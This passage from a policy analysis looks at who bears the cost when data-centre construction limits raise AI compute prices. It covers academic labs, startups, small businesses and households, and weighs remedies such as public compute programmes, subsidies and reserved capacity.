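A larger study of published papers had similar results. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. Among the 2025 papers that reported how many chips they used, only 11.7% used nine or more. The median paper's hardware had a top speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to four A100s or about 1.3 H100s. However, only 38.5% of the papers reported both the type and number of chips,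 and the sample includes papers from industry.

Most academics also don't rent computing power. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that almost half of the British compute users surveyed by the consultancy Technopolis used local or private clusters, and that national facilities provided just under a third of academic usage. The survey probably overrepresents people who already used national facilities, because of how Technopolis invited responses.

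A researcher who uses the university's own machines pays nothing extra when rental prices go up. Many academics therefore wouldn't be the first to pay, and some wouldn't notice for years. If a construction limit made chips cheaper, they could gain when their university next buys some.

But few academics rent compute partly because they already can't afford it. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes public cloud services as good enough for leading research but often "prohibitively expensive." A further price increase takes little compute away from researchers who were already priced out, though it makes it harder for them to start renting.

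Academics who rely on public supercomputers can still have to rent computing power. In Australia, demand for AI research has overstretched public supercomputers and forced academics to use private facilities that may not suit them, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026).

Rich universities can protect themselves by buying their own chips. Harvard is considering spending about $25 million on a cluster roughly the size of its existing one, which has about 1,100 chips, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). That is about $23,000 per chip. Renting 1,100 H100s nonstop at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $26 million a year, so Harvard could recover the purchase price in about a year of heavy use, not counting electricity and staff.

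Allen and Taufer compared 146 American universities that have the highest level of research activity. Those in states that historically receive little federal research money spent a median of $6.1 million on computing research in fiscal year 2024, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere. *Cultivating Multidisciplinary AI Workforce Development on iTiger GPU Cluster* (Sharif, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the University of Memphis set up its region's first mid-sized chip cluster only in 2024, with NSF money. Researchers at poorer universities are more likely to need rented chips for large experiments, but less likely to have the budget for them.

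Losing some compute may do little damage to the average researcher's work. Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times the computing hardware ranked only about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. If more hardware caused all of that difference, a 17% cut would lower a paper's rank by about 0.3 points. But this estimate leaves out experiments that researchers had to abandon, since those never became papers.

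### Small businesses and nonprofits

There appear to be no good surveys of how much compute nonprofits and ordinary small businesses use. An accounting firm or a food bank that uses AI probably subscribes to a finished model and doesn't rent chips. A compute shortage affects it only if the AI company raises its prices, limits use or its service becomes unreliable.

In early 2026, AI companies limited usage more than they raised prices. GitHub put new caps on its coding assistant, Windsurf replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas, and Anthropic tightened its session limits while offering extra use at quiet times. OpenAI started charging businesses for its coding agent by the token instead of by the message. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's programming interface was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8. That is about 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes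 at the 99.99% availability that established cloud companies usually achieve. Large customers could switch to another supplier, as the software company Retool did, and so could many small ones.

Prices for finished AI services don't always follow chip rents, as their 39% fall in November 2026 showed. A small business can also protect itself by switching to a cheaper model, and Ornn's figures for open models suggest there are plenty of cheaper options.

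Startups that sell AI products are the small businesses most at risk. They need compute for every customer they serve, and many have thin margins. Suppose a startup charges $100, spends $60 on compute and $30 on everything else, and keeps $10. If compute costs rise 20%, it spends $12 more and loses $2. For a law firm that spends 1% of its revenue on AI, the same increase would add costs equal to only 0.2% of revenue.

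### When a rule covers small users directly

A small organization can be exempt from a rule and still pay higher prices because of it. New York's pause starts at 50 megawatts, and the main size test in the federal moratorium bill starts at 20. Harvard's planned $25 million cluster would need less than one megawatt, assuming a frontier site's typical cost per megawatt. Even an ordinary company data center usually has 5 to 10 megawatts, according to Mathilda Scott's policy brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government.

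Some local rules apply to smaller facilities. Santa Fe County's new limit is one megawatt, barely above what Harvard's cluster would use. A similar limit in a university town could stop a university from building a modest research cluster, although it might not need a permit if it put the chips in an existing building.

A size threshold doesn't protect organizations that rent computing power, because the chips they use are usually in a big cloud company's data center, which the rule covers. If a 50-megawatt threshold stops that company from expanding, a lab with no data center of its own may pay more, while a small firm with its own server room carries on as before.

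Limits on frontier developers can affect small users without applying to them. California's SB 27 wouldn't cover any university, and its research cap could even help small users if it freed chips for them.

### Who else pays, and who gains

The owners of working data centers gain most directly from a construction limit. When Krea agreed to pay an extra 90 cents an hour, its supplier's cost of running the chip probably stayed about the same, so most of the increase was profit. Digital Today reports that higher fees made cloud companies considerably more profitable. Much of what small users lose in higher rents therefore goes to these owners, but the work that nobody does because compute costs too much is a loss to everyone.

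Limits on compute can reduce sales for chipmakers, work for builders and tax revenue for local governments. Scott reports that a typical data center employs about 1,500 workers during construction but far fewer once it opens. In fiscal year 2023, data centers brought Loudoun County, Virginia, $733 million in tax revenue, by the governor's figures. But Virginia also exempted data centers from nearly $1 billion in sales tax, according to a 2023 state study, and Texas spent about $1 billion subsidizing them in fiscal year 2025. A limit can therefore reduce a county's tax revenue even when it saves the state money on subsidies.

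Households could gain through lower electricity bills. Data centers can raise bills when utilities build power lines and plants for them and spread the cost over all customers, or when their extra demand raises the wholesale price of electricity because supply is tight. But data centers can also lower bills if the grid has spare capacity and they pay a fair share of its fixed costs. The effect on households therefore depends on local supply and on how regulators set rates.

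Data centers use a substantial share of American electricity. They used about 4.4% in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028, according to estimates in Scott's brief. A 100-megawatt site running at full power uses as much as about 81,000 homes. These consumption figures can't show how much a construction pause would save a household.

Household electricity bills also depend on where a blocked data center goes instead. Many American grids cross state lines, so a data center that moves to a neighboring state may still raise wholesale power prices for households in both states. If it moves abroad, American households avoid the extra demand. High leakage to other countries would therefore benefit both American households and small users who can rent computing from the foreign sites.

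A pause would spread its gains across many households and concentrate its losses on far fewer compute customers. If it saved a million households $5 a month each, the total would be $60 million a year. A 20% rise in compute rental prices would cost customers the same amount if they had been spending $300 million a year and didn't cut back. At $2.74 an hour, $300 million rents about 12,500 H100s for a year. Hardly any household would notice saving $60 a year, but a lab or startup might have to drop a project.

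### What it would cost to protect small users

Protecting academic labs from higher compute prices would cost little compared with building frontier data centers. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American program that gives researchers access to computing, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years as a pilot, according to Allen and Taufer. If each had an annual compute budget of $100,000, covering a 20% price increase would cost $18 million a year. Together they would use the equivalent of about 3,750 H100s running nonstop, or 0.2% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so helping them would hardly raise prices for anyone else.

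Subsidies work less well when they cover a large part of the market. If supply can't grow and the government gives every small business a credit for compute, the businesses bid against one another and much of the money ends up with data center owners. A research agency could avoid some of this by awarding labs a set number of chip-hours and buying them in bulk on long contracts. The agency would then bear the risk of a price increase, which it can manage better than a single lab. Some grants already give researchers access to commercial AI models through NSF and Department of Energy partnerships.

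Researchers who use public machines don't pay rental prices, but someone has to decide who gets access. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a center to run NAIRR permanently. Allen and Taufer point out that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national resources. Without quick, simple applications for newcomers, a bigger public program could mostly help universities that are already well equipped. NSF's existing program for sharing supercomputers offers small allocations with fast approval, but its current award is due to end in 2027.

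Britain has built more. The first stage of its AI Research Resource cost £250 million and paid for two supercomputers, which 43 universities have used for 414 projects, Salmon reports. That is about £600,000 per university project, though the machines also serve companies and will support many more projects. The consultancy London Economics found that capacity was enough at first but that demand now seems to be reaching the limit, as startups get access too. Small businesses and academics could have to compete for the same public machines.

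The British government plans to make the resource twenty times bigger by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. Technopolis forecasts that British demand for AI compute will grow even faster, from 33–40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The starting figure is hard to believe, because it would keep at least 3.8 million H100s busy all year, more than twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to how much public compute Britain needs.

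Public compute won't put universities at the frontier. Allen and Taufer note that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, while Epoch AI identified none from academia. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that efforts to widen access were unlikely to narrow the research gap between large companies and everyone else by much. But that gap existed long before the recent construction limits, and a remedy for those limits only has to replace what small users lose because of them.

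A government could also require large data centers to reserve part of their capacity for small users. One percent of a 100-megawatt site is one megawatt, slightly more than Harvard's planned cluster would use. The owner and its other customers would bear the cost instead of taxpayers. The rule would have to control the price and the contract length, because reserved chips are no use to a lab that has to sign for three years. It would also have to stop buyers from reselling cheap compute at the market price.

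Nvidia's 51% quota for non-Chinese customers suggests that suppliers can manage such a rule. The GAIN AI Act's priority for American chip buyers would have done less for small users, since few of them buy chips. Some small users are getting help without the government. The venture capital firm General Catalyst has been working to set up a shared pool of chips for the startups it funds and to negotiate with cloud companies on their behalf.

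Size thresholds cost taxpayers almost nothing, but they mainly help organizations that own their machines. They also give developers a reason to build several 49-megawatt sites under a 50-megawatt limit, unless the rule counts neighboring sites together. Public research machines need a separate exemption, because a national supercomputer can be big enough to be restricted by the same limit as a commercial data center. Without that exemption, a government could fund new public compute that its own limit prohibits.
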